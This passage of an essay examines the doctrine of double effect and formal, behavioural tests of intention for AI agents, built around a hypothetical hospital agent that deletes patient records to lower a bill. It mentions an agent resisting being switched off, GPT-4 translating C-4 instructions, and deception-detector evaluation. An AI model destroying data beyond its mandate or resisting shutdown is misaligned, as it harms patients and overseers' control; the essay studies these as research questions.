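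Bennett accepted that this difference is real but could not see why it should matter morally. Both bombers would be glad to hear that many civilians had died, since a low death toll would suggest to the strategic bomber that his bombs had missed. A defender of the doctrine might answer that a surviving civilian gives the terror bomber a reason to drop another bomb, whereas the strategic bomber can be pleased that someone survived. Bennett replied that this matters only if the raid might fail, and the doctrine is supposed to hold even when the deaths are certain. That is a fair objection to a moral principle, but in practice plans often fail, and a hospital has good reason to care whether its agent would come back for the surviving copy.

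### The trolley and the loop

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) develops a case that the philosopher Philippa Foot invented. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In an online BBC poll of about 14,000 people, roughly 77 per cent said that the bystander should turn it. In another version, the bystander is on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man into its path. Everyone Thomson asked about this case said that pushing him would be wrong.

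Double effect gives a neat explanation. The death on the side track is a side effect of moving the trolley, while the man on the bridge is the means of stopping it. Thomson considered checking whether an agent uses someone by imagining that the victim vanishes just before the agent acts. The bystander could still save the five if the man on the side track vanished, but if the man on the bridge vanished, there would be no one to push. The check works for victims who are useful to the agent but not for victims who are in the way. In version B, for example, the hospital would already have had its saving if the records had vanished beforehand.

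Thomson then changed the case so that the side track loops back to the main line and leads to the five from the other side. The one man on the side track is heavy enough to stop the trolley, but if he were not there, it would go round the loop and kill the five. His body is now as necessary to the rescue as the body of the man on the bridge, so the doctrine seems to forbid turning the trolley. Thomson thought a little extra track could not make that much difference, and that the bystander may still turn the trolley.

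Thomson's own explanation relied on rights. The bystander redirects an existing threat toward fewer people, and turning a trolley does not in itself violate anyone's rights, whereas pushing a man off a bridge does, even if he lands unhurt. She admitted that she could not say why redirecting an existing threat should have this special status. She later changed her mind and argued that a bystander may not turn the trolley even in the original case. Anyone who agrees with her later view can accept the doctrine's verdict on the loop, so the loop is a weaker objection to the doctrine than it first appears.

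Frances Kamm tried to save both the intuition and the distinction with her doctrine of triple effect. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, explains it with Kamm's party example. Some friends want to give a party for fun but wouldn't if they had to clean up alone. They expect the guests to feel indebted and help, so they go ahead. They give the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. Kamm thinks only acting in order to produce an effect counts as intending it.

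Kamm argues that the bystander in the loop case turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. Turning it creates a new threat, since the trolley could now reach them from behind, but the man on the track happens to block its way. The bystander acts because the man will be hit, but not in order to hit him. Kamm supports this with another case, in which the trolley would jump over the man unless someone gave it an extra push. A bystander who intended to hit the man would be ready to give that push, but the bystander in the loop case need not be ready to do so. He could even turn the trolley and then run to pull the man clear.

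Liao doubts that anyone has the goal of saving five people from a trolley coming from the front. The trolley would also kill them from behind, so the bystander's aim is more naturally described as keeping it from hitting them at all. He also argues that a person can intend a harm without being ready to do anything extra to bring it about. Suppose your enemy asks you to pass the nuts, not knowing that they contain something he is fatally allergic to, and you pass them because you see that they will kill him. You intend to kill him even if you would not try another method if he changed his mind. Together, the two objections make it hard to deny that the man in the loop is part of the bystander's means.

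Kamm's distinction still describes a possible kind of agent. Suppose the hospital's provider charges a large fee for deleting a volume whenever another copy of its contents exists. An agent might delete the volume only because it knows no other copy exists, yet never delete another copy to avoid the fee. Like a version B agent, it would not delete the volume if the records would survive, but like a version A agent, it would leave any backup alone, so a single test would easily misclassify it.

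### Civilians who only need to seem dead

Bennett's most damaging argument is that, by his test, even the terror bomber doesn't intend the civilians' deaths. The bomber wants to frighten the enemy into surrendering, and his plan would work just as well if the civilians only seemed dead and got up unharmed after the war. He therefore intends their bodies to be out of action until then and merely foresees that they will be dead. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that such a narrow conception of means makes the doctrine "limitlessly permissive".

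This is the closeness problem, which Foot had already raised with a story about explorers trapped in a flooding cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth. They have dynamite, and they might claim they want only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot thought this claim would be ridiculous, but she also saw how hard it is to say when a harm is too close to the intended event to count as merely foreseen. The version B agent could similarly claim that it only needs the archive to find no copy of the records on the day it closes the account, because the saving would stand even if someone recovered them a week later.

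The lawyer Charles Fried replied that stabbing a man or blowing him up just is harming him, so nobody can intend the explosion without intending the harm. Bennett answered that two descriptions can fit one act without both being intended. A man who pulls a trigger and accidentally kills his wife has done one thing, but he intended to pull the trigger, not to kill her. Gilbert Harman suggested that if the bomber has never distinguished being dead from seeming dead, he cannot intend one without the other. This could explain why an unreflective bomber intends the deaths. But asking him Bennett's question would make him aware of the distinction, and it would be strange if he stopped intending the deaths because someone had asked him about them.

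Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, distinguishes direct from indirect agency. In direct agency, an agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves its purpose. In indirect agency, it harms people without involving them in that way. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the terror bomber intends the deaths. He intends to drop bombs on the civilians and needs them to be there, so he acts directly even if he only wants them to look dead. Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because it treats the victims as if they were available for the agent's purposes. Under this test, the version B agent acts directly on the patients' records, even if it needs them to be missing only briefly. The version A agent acts indirectly, because it would have done the same thing if the volume had been empty.

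Quinn's revision has drawbacks. Under it, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his friends acts directly, because he uses his own body, though defenders of double effect have traditionally called his death a side effect. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) describes another case. Jack wants Sam out of the library so that he can ask Mary for a date. He sends Sam to a coffeehouse with an invented story about the music there, knowing that drunk drivers are racing on the way and will probably kill him. Jack's agency is direct because he needs Sam to leave, although Sam's death is no more part of his plan than the civilians' deaths are part of the strategic bomber's. Quinn could accept that result, since Jack's conduct is appalling however his agency is classified.

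Fischer and his co-authors also give a pair of cases in which Quinn's test is harder to accept. A bomb is about to destroy some valuable books. In the first case, the people who want to save the books send Mary to carry the bomb away without telling her what it is, and it kills her. In the second, they carry the bomb to the table where she is working and run. Under Quinn's test, sending Mary away with the bomb harms her directly and leaving it beside her harms her indirectly, so leaving it beside her should be easier to justify, other things being equal. Fischer and his co-authors think the two are equally bad, and it is hard to disagree.

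Another way to repair the doctrine is to keep the word "intend" and examine what the intended event consists of. FitzPatrick (2006) takes this approach in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* to answer Bennett's charge of arbitrariness. FitzPatrick argues that a man's death is not a further event caused by his being blown to pieces, because being in pieces is one way for a human body to be dead. Explorers who intend to blow him to pieces therefore intend his death. The factory's destruction does not consist in anyone's death, so the deaths of people living nearby remain a side effect.

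This deals well with the cave. It also gives a sensible answer in version A, where deleting a disk and destroying its contents might seem to be the same event. The records are lost only because no other copy exists. If one did, the same deletion would leave them safe, so their loss is a further consequence. Bennett's terror bomber is more difficult, since lying still for months is not the same as being dead. A defender has to say that the bomber's real plan is to blow the civilians apart, and that the temporary stillness is just a philosopher's redescription of that plan. This is probably true of any actual bomber, but the defender then needs a rule for choosing between descriptions of a plan, and closeness was already a problem about descriptions. According to the encyclopedia, no clear solution has emerged.

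### Judging the act or the agent

Thomson and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon have a more basic objection to the doctrine, which is that an agent's intentions affect what we should think of the agent, but not whether the act is permissible. Thomson imagined a pilot wondering whether he may bomb a factory next to a children's hospital. She thought he should find out how much the factory matters and how many children will die, and that it would be very odd to tell him to examine his own intentions.

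Scanlon, in *Intention and Permissibility*, attributes the doctrine's appeal to a confusion between two uses of moral principles. People use them beforehand to decide what to do, and afterwards to judge how someone reached a decision. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon argues that terror bombing is wrong because it lacks what could justify killing civilians in war. Destroying a munitions factory could justify those deaths, but frightening the survivors could not. A bomber who hits the factory hoping to kill civilians may be a terrible person, but someone with better motives would have been permitted to do the same thing.

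Scanlon makes an exception that is important for machines. Intentions can have predictive significance, because someone's aim affects what they are likely to do next. If some of the human pilots on the raid want civilians dead, they may kill more civilians than destroying the target requires. Someone who rejected double effect entirely could therefore still want to know whether the hospital's agent was version A or version B before giving it access to another volume.

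Defenders have several answers. McMahan (2009) argues that some lasting beliefs, shared across many cultures, seem to presuppose that intention can affect permissibility. One is the belief that terrorism differs from acts of war that kill as many people. A theory that rejects so many of these beliefs needs to explain them all, although their age does not make them true. Masek (2010), in *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect*, bases permissibility partly on how an act shapes the character of the person who does it. This explains why the pilot would examine their own intentions, but it also means that whether the pilot may harm the civilians depends partly on how doing so would affect the pilot's character.

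Thomson (1999), in *Physician-Assisted Suicide*, argues that if others may encourage a doctor to help a patient die regardless of the doctor's intentions, then the doctor may do so regardless of his intentions. Walen replies that this doesn't follow, because an outsider can have good reason to want an act done for its results even if the person doing it has no right to do it with a particular aim. A defender of the doctrine can also set aside the agent's actual state of mind and ask whether someone could have done the same thing for acceptable reasons. That version is easier to apply to a machine, but it would permit the bomber to hit the factory out of hatred.

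Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, object that the two bombers kill the same number of people with the same probability, so one raid is as bad as the other if the military benefit is also the same. Many of them think the reluctance to push the man off the bridge is natural but mistaken. The dispute is hard to settle with examples because real terror raids and factory raids differ in much more than intention. According to Moschella, who defends the doctrine, the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff says he sees no difference in what is permissible once everything except intention is held fixed. His opponents say they still see a difference in such cases.

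### How people use the word "intentionally"

Both sides appeal to ordinary judgments about what someone intended, and those judgments depend partly on whether the result was good. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

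Eighty-two per cent of those who read about the harm said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of the others said that he had helped it intentionally. Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who sends his men to the top of a hill. The lieutenant knows that this will move them into the line of fire in one version and out of it in the other. Seventy-seven per cent said that he had intentionally moved the men into the line of fire, and 30 per cent said that he had intentionally moved them out of it. His attitude was the same in both versions, so the difference in answers came from the side effect.

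According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Richard Holton's explanation is that people break a norm intentionally if they know they are breaking it, but follow one intentionally only if they intend to follow it. If so, people may be using "intentionally" sensibly, but to mean something other than what the agent aimed at. That would fit the man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house, and it would not undermine the distinction between means and side effects. People may instead decide first whether an act was wrong and then describe its harm as intended or foreseen to match. That would be a problem for the doctrine, which would then be explaining moral judgments with descriptions that those judgments had produced.

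On either explanation, human ratings are an unreliable measure of what an AI model was aiming at. Suppose a laboratory showed volunteers the logs of two runs in which an agent deleted a volume to save money, knowing what was on it. In one run the volume held patient records, and in the other it held spyware that the hospital wanted removed. If Knobe's result carries over, the volunteers will call the loss of the records intentional far more often, although the agent's plan was the same. A classifier trained on their answers would learn to label bad outcomes as bad aims. It would be safer to ask the volunteers whether the agent would still have deleted the volume if its contents had survived, and to check their answers on matched pairs of good and bad side effects.

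### Can a machine act for the right reasons?

The doctrine assumes an agent that acts for reasons, and some philosophers doubt that a machine can be one. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made the best-known version of this argument, about weapons that choose their own targets, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity and joins the army when his country goes to war against them for a just cause. He obeys every order and kills only legitimate targets. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think there is still something wrong with sending him, because he kills for the wrong reasons. They think there is also something wrong with sending an autonomous weapon, because it would kill for no moral reason. They allow that other considerations could outweigh this, for instance if the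 weapon made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Michael Robillard replied in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that the argument treats the weapon as making real decisions while denying that it could be responsible for them. If the weapon is not an agent, the decisions belong to the people who designed and deployed it, who can have good or bad reasons. If it is an agent, he sees no reason not to hold it responsible. Scanlon's followers could object to an earlier step in the argument, the example of the racist soldier. On their view, the soldier's hatred counts against him and gives his commanders reason to worry about what he will do next, but it does not make his lawful shots impermissible.

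A machine with no intentions would meet only half of Mangan's second condition, which requires the agent to intend the good effect and not to intend the harm. Bennett's account of intention is less demanding. He followed Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that what people intend depends on which of their beliefs explain their behaviour. An AI model could meet a version of that standard if it had internal states that worked like beliefs about the records and the bill, and if changing one of those states changed what it did. It would not need to feel regret or understand why patients matter. Purves and his co-authors could accept this and still say that the machine lacks moral reasons, since a state that tracks the electricity bill is not concern for a patient.

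## How can intention be defined so that it can be tested?

Bennett worked out what people intend by asking which of their beliefs explain their behaviour. Computer scientists have since turned much the same idea into definitions that a program can calculate. Compagno observes in *A counterfactual view of intention* that formal theories of decision identify the best choice but aren't meant to explain why somebody chose as they did. A formal definition of intention uses such a theory to explain a choice already made. The test is to change one outcome in a model of the situation and calculate whether the agent would still choose the same way.

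### The hospital as a set of equations

A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each one depends on others. The hospital case can be modeled with three variables, each either 1 or 0. D is 1 if the agent deletes the volume, L is 1 if the records disappear, and S is 1 if the bill falls. In version A, deletion causes both the loss of the records and the lower bill, so L = D and S = D. In version B, deletion causes the loss, and the loss lowers the bill, so L = D and S = L.

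Both models fit the facts, because in each one all three variables are 1 if the agent deletes and 0 if it doesn't. Their predictions differ under an intervention, which sets one variable from outside and overrides its equation. If a fire destroys the records while the agent does nothing, the bill falls in version B but not in version A.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in ranking questions by how much a model must contain to answer them. Correlations are enough to predict that a hospital with a lower bill has probably lost its records. Predicting how the fire would affect the bill requires knowing the direction of causation. The most demanding questions, including whether an agent intended a loss, are counterfactual, about what would have happened in a case that has already turned out differently.

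Intention also depends on what the agent wants, so the model needs a utility function, which assigns a number to every complete outcome. Suppose the saving is worth 10 to the agent and the effort of deleting is worth −1. In versions A and B, the loss of the records is worth −2, since the agent would mildly prefer to keep them. In version C, the loss is worth 10 and the saving is worth 0. Deleting is therefore worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 in versions A and B, and 10 − 1 = 9 in version C. Doing nothing is worth 0, so all three agents delete.

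### Removing the reason to act

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin with the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends Rufus's death. He does not intend Sibella's death, because he would still plant the bomb if she were about to die anyway.

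The simple idea fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, planting the bomb to kill Sibella would still be worthwhile, and the same holds with the two reversed. Louis would then seem to intend neither death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of outcomes. An agent intends to affect an outcome by taking action a if the outcome belongs to some set O′ for which

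EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O′ fixed as a would have left it)

for at least one alternative action a′. EU is expected utility, the average over everything the agent thinks might happen, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. In words, once the outcomes in the set are going to turn out as a would have made them, some alternative becomes at least as good as a. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it would be enough. Fixing both deaths makes doing nothing worth 100 to Louis, as much as planting the bomb, while fixing one makes it worth only 50. He intends both.

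Minimality also excludes side effects. In version A, if the saving and the loss were both going to happen anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 − 2 = 8, more than the 7 from acting. But if only the saving were going to happen anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, so the saving alone is enough to make the agent stop. The loss is therefore left out of the set.

The person building the model has to choose the alternatives, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the reference set. In their example, this choice changes what a philanthropist called Daniel is judged to intend. Daniel values each school and each clinic at 1. His chosen programme supports five schools and four clinics, a rival programme supports two schools and five clinics, and either costs him 1 in overheads. Suppose the reference set contains the rival. If the five schools were fixed, meaning they would be supported whatever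 he did, the rival would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, more than the 8 he gets now, so he apparently intends to help only schools. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he would switch to it only if both the schools and the clinics were fixed, so he intends to help both.

For the hospital, a useful addition to the reference set is copying the records before deleting the volume. Suppose the effort of copying subtracts 3 from the value of this option for the version A agent. Copying first is then worth 10 − 1 − 3 = 6, less than the 7 the agent gets by deleting without a copy. If copying took no effort, copying first would be worth 9 and the agent would do it. By the definition, the agent now intends both to lower the bill and to avoid the effort of copying, which explains why the agent made no backup. The loss of the records is still a side effect.

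### Two guarantees

Guaranteeing an outcome that deletion would have produced changes what the agent gets by leaving the volume alone, but not the value of deleting it. So each test compares the same value for deletion with a new value for leaving the volume alone.

| | Delete the volume | Leave it, loss guaranteed | Leave it, saving guaranteed | The loss is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 7 | −2 | 10 | a side effect |
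| Version B | 7 | 8 | 10 | a means |
| Version C | 9 | 10 | 0 | an end |

If the loss is guaranteed, the version A agent still deletes, because otherwise there would be a loss and no saving. The version B agent stops, because the missing records now lower the bill without any effort from it. The version C agent stops too, because it already has what it wanted. If the saving is guaranteed instead, the agents in versions A and B stop, and the version C agent still deletes. Both guarantees are needed to tell all three agents apart.

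The result for version C calls for some caution because a tester can rule out only the further ends that they thought to guarantee. An agent that destroyed the records to hide a billing fraud would respond in the same way to both guarantees, although losing the records would be its means of avoiding discovery.

In Bennett's question, we suppose that the records survive the deletion, while in the guarantee we suppose that they disappear without it. The two tests agree about versions A and B, but they disagree about the agent that deletes the volume only because there is no other copy and therefore no large fee to pay. That agent would not delete the volume if the records survived, so Bennett's question makes their loss look like a means. But the agent would still delete the volume to stop the charge if the records were going to disappear anyway, so the loss is a side effect under Halpern and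 Kleiman-Weiner's definition, in line with Kamm's distinction.

Mixed motives are another problem for the definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who assigns a value of 10 to good grades, 10 to the job they lead to, and −1 to studying. Studying is therefore worth 19 to her. If she were certain to get the job anyway, not studying would be worth only 10, so she would still study. If she were certain to get good grades anyway, she would also get the job, so not studying would be worth 20 and she would stop. Because the grades are enough by themselves, the job is not in a minimal set, and the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get a job. Similarly, it implies that an agent halfway between versions B and C, which wanted both the loss and the saving it brought, would not intend the saving. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can fix this by adding a variable for whatever the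 student enjoys about good grades, such as a sense of accomplishment, but someone has to notice that the variable is missing.

The closeness problem also arises when choosing the model's variables. In the trolley case with the loop, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the bystander intends the man's death if one variable covers his being hit and killed, but intends only that he be hit if these are separate variables. Similarly, if the model separated "the archive finds no copy today" from "nobody can ever recover the records", a version B agent could count as intending only the first. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable when the agent cannot imagine one event without the other, which is close to Harman's answer to Bennett and has the same weakness.

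Logical rules for reasoning about intentions raise a related difficulty, which *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) calls the problem of side effects. Suppose the rules require an agent that intends one thing to also intend whatever it knows to be equivalent. Then a version A agent that knows the volume will be gone if and only if the records are gone must intend to lose the records. The paper drops that requirement. A causal model avoids the problem differently, because two variables can have different effects even if they always take the same value.

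### Fixing outcomes only where the agent makes a difference

Intending to affect a variable is less specific than intending a particular result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending to "bring about" a result. The agent must intend to affect the variable, must think the result possible, and must not expect any other possible result for that variable to be better.

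Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found that this addition makes the definition count some unintended outcomes as intended and miss some intended ones. In their example, an algorithm wants a user to keep watching and can achieve this by recommending addictive shows. The best possible result for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens but which the algorithm cannot influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore implies that the algorithm intends the watching that happens while the user is asleep, but not the watching that its addictive shows cause.

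Ward and colleagues solve this problem by holding outcomes fixed only in particular settings, where a setting specifies how every chance event in the model turns out. They imagine a spy who sends enemy submarines signals that lead them into minefields. The spy intends a submarine to go toward the mines when his signal gets through. If the signal doesn't get through and the submarine happens to go that way, he does not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever he did.

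Their full definition applies to policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if some set of outcomes and settings, including that one, satisfies

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with those outcomes fixed as π would leave them, in those settings only)

for an alternative policy π′, and if nothing can be removed from either the outcomes or the settings. Suppose there is a small chance each night that a fault at the provider destroys the hospital's records before the agent acts. If the version B agent deletes the volume without knowing about the fault, it intentionally causes the loss on an ordinary night but not on a night when the fault has already struck. Fixing the loss on the night of the fault would change nothing, so that setting drops out.

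The definition still requires the set to be minimal, so it has the same problem with the student and her job. Its advantage is that it links intention to causation. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Actual causation refines the test of whether the outcome would have happened without the act, so that it handles cases with a backup. If Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't, her throw is still the cause, even though the bottle would have broken anyway.

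This definition implies that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it believes it cannot influence. That is sensible for the sleeping user but harder to accept for some murders. An assassin may be certain that a colleague will shoot the victim if he does not. The definition then implies that he cannot intentionally cause the victim's death, however much he wants it.

Two further theorems concern the diagram of a causal model, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, a path of arrows must run from its decision through the outcome to something it values. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the outcome intentional. The same conditions identify what Everitt and others had earlier called an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent could gain by controlling some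 variable on the way to its goal. For instance, a robot sent to fetch coffee may intentionally obtain beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because its plan depends on each of these.

In the hospital case, the diagram can rule out intent, but establishing it also takes the numbers. The version A agent dislikes losing the records, so an arrow from the loss to its utility completes the path, even though the loss is a side effect. If the agent didn't care about the records, that arrow would be missing and the diagram would be enough to rule out intent. An auditor who used the diagram as a test of guilt would therefore clear the indifferent agent and suspect the one that had some concern for patients.

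### Legal definitions for algorithms

Ashton drew on criminal law to write definitions of intent that do not depend on how an AI system is built. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, can foresee that its action may cause it, and aims at it. The agent also directly intends any result that has to happen on the way to one it intends, which Ashton calls means-end intent. It obliquely intends a side effect if the effect is almost certain to follow from the action, or from the action together with the result it aims at.

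Under these definitions, version C of the hospital case is direct intent, version B is means-end intent and version A is oblique intent. The means-end clause is a little too narrow, however, because it covers only necessary steps. Suppose the version B agent could also have closed the archive through a slow form but chose to destroy the records. Destroying them was then not strictly necessary for the saving, but it was still how the agent got the saving, and the guarantee would show this.

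The bigger problem is the word "aims". Ashton counts an aim as explicit if the agent desires the result, and as implicit if the agent could have done something that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. The version A agent could have left the volume alone, so by this definition it implicitly aimed at losing the records and directly intended the loss. The clause on implicit aims therefore counts avoidable side effects as directly intended, which removes the difference between version A and the other two.

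The implicit-aim clause also leaves almost no cases of oblique intent. The man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance could have left the bomb at home, which would have made the passengers' deaths less likely. The clause therefore implies that he directly intends those deaths, yet Ashton presents them as the standard example of oblique intent. And because a directly intended result only has to be foreseeable, not likely, the clause also covers harms that are far from certain. Anyone who drives to work can foresee a small chance of hitting a pedestrian and could have stayed home instead, so the clause would count that harm as directly intended.

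Ashton defends the clause as a description of what courts do. If someone of sound mind picks up a gun they know to be loaded, points it at another person's head and fires, nobody needs further proof that they meant to harm. This describes well how a jury infers an aim from conduct, but the inference works because people seldom fire at someone's head for any other purpose. Deleting a storage volume has an obvious purpose other than harm. Ashton also thinks that choosing the action least likely to cause harm is a reasonable way to control an agent, though a self-driving car that followed the rule strictly might never leave the garage. The rule has some merit as a precaution for engineers, but it doesn't identify aims.

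Ashton has since proposed a counterfactual version of the clause for agents that do not assign numbers to outcomes. Under it, an agent aims at a result if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to produce that result. By this test, the version A agent did not aim at losing the volume's contents, because it would still have deleted the volume if they were safe. But the test is essentially Bennett's question, so it would count the agent that was only avoiding a fee as aiming at the result.

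Definitions from philosophy and law also complement each other. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to the insurance bomber. The payout is worth 100 to him, a shopping trip he could take instead is worth 1, and the deaths have negative value. If the payout were guaranteed whatever he did, he would go shopping. If only the deaths were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb. Under this definition, he therefore intends the payout but not the deaths.

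Ashton addresses this by adding a separate test for oblique intent. A side effect is obliquely intended if its probability is above some threshold, such as 0.95, given either the action alone or that the action achieves its aim. By this test, the bomber also obliquely intends not to go shopping, but that doesn't matter in a definition meant for crimes. The test requires a utility function only to establish that the agent intended something. After that, an investigator who knew only what the hospital's agent expected to happen could apply it.

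Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires a utility for every combination of variable values, including impossible ones. Ashton asks whether the bomber should gain utility from an insurance payout in a world where no plane exploded. If the utility function gives him none, it already encodes the payout's dependence on the explosion, which the causal model was supposed to supply. In practice, the hospital can avoid the problem by making the otherwise impossible combination possible. It could persuade the provider to waive the charge, then see whether the agent still deletes anything.

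### Reading intention from behaviour

Nobody can look inside a language model and find that it values a lower bill at 10. Some agents may not even have beliefs about consequences. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a definition of intention from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff to programs that learn from rewards without learning to predict outcomes. Under this definition, an agent must want a result, believe that its action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition does not mention planning, and a program trained on rewards might be said to want them. But the paper acknowledges that the program's learned habits may not count as beliefs.

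Ward and colleagues also give a second definition that refers only to behaviour, so a tester doesn't need to know what the agent believes or wants. The tester guarantees, in the agent's actual surroundings, the outcome that its policy would have produced. If the agent then acts differently, and no smaller change would have made it do so, it behaviourally intended that outcome.

They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on utilities under two assumptions. The first is that the system is robustly optimal, meaning it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility under every possible intervention. The second is that it departs from the alternative policy only when doing so is strictly better. The central step of the proof is that fixing an outcome at the value the original policy would have produced does not change that policy's expected utility. If the policy is still strictly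 better than every alternative, an optimal agent has no reason to switch. A switch therefore shows that the outcome was part of the agent's reason for acting.

The requirement about ties matters because an agent's indifference can mislead a tester. Suppose deleting the volume took the version B agent no effort. With the loss guaranteed, deleting and doing nothing would both be worth 8. Judged by its utilities, the agent still intends the loss, since doing nothing has become just as good. But an indifferent agent might delete the volume anyway, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the loss was a side effect.

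The assumption of optimality is much stronger. A version B agent that didn't notice the records were already gone would keep deleting and look like version A. A version A agent might be alarmed that patient records were missing and stop to report it, which would make it look like version B. The tester also has to describe the situation with the same variables and arrows that the agent uses, or the intervention won't mean the same thing to both of them.

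### The coin, the banana and the translated instructions

Ward and colleagues first tried the behavioural definition on existing experiments with CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In the usual training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained this way, the agent kept running to the end. Its behaviour did not change when the coin was guaranteed, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin.

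Both agents would have seemed to be after the coin before the researchers moved it. The trial shows clearly how two aims can produce the same behaviour in training, and how a small change can distinguish them. Ward and colleagues did not test every set of outcomes that included the coin, so they show only that it was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's run. It could still have been one of several reasons.

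Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, by adding a sentence to a prompt and checking whether the meaning of the reply changed. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended an aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. That is plausible, but the added sentence also made it less risky to recommend aspirin, since professionals would soon arrive.

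The next trial had a better control. GPT-4 was given the goal of making the user say "banana" once. When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that a banana was a good choice, but if the user had mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. So the change in its behaviour depended on the user saying the target word, not just on the user naming a fruit. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys and moved on once the user had said the word. Ward and colleagues count getting the user to say "monkey" as an instrumental goal, or a means.

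The last trial shows how a simple reading of the definition can go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making the plastic explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Because GPT-4 stopped translating once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the simple reading implies that it had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

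Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive. It would then not have intended to teach anyone about C-4, because its model of the situation did not include that outcome. Similarly, a man on his way to murder his uncle does not intentionally kill him if he accidentally runs over a pedestrian without knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions all along, and the mention of C-4 changed the balance between its training to be helpful and its training to avoid harm. Ward and colleagues think the teaching might then have been intentional.

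Even on the second explanation, the trial does not establish intent. The added sentence both guaranteed the user's knowledge and put the name of an explosive into the request. A third prompt could separate these effects, for example one in which the user says that they *don't* know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 also refused that prompt, the name would explain the refusal, and there would be no need to suppose an intention.

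This difficulty affects most tests that change a prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that altering the context easily changes what a language model believes, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to role-play. If testers told the hospital's agent that the records were already gone, it might believe them, play along as if it were a story, or suspect that the message was the real instruction. A safer method would be to remove copies of the records from a realistic test system and let the agent discover that they are missing.

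The GPT-4 trials are early demonstrations on an old model. Ward and colleagues show a single exchange for each prompt and judge for themselves whether the meaning has changed. One different reply might be due to chance, so a serious test would repeat each prompt many times and compare how often the behaviour changes.

### From a verdict to a measurement

Other researchers have tried to measure intention by degrees. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) proposes a method for examining an agent's policy after it has caused harm, and *Towards Responsible AI* develops the approach further. Roughly, the closer the agent's choices came to maximising the probability of the harm, the stronger the evidence of intent. This works well for a car that had many chances to avoid a collision and took none, but it can't distinguish between the hospital's agents, because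 all three made the loss certain. The 2023 paper rightly claims only to detect behaviour that is *consistent* with an intention to harm.
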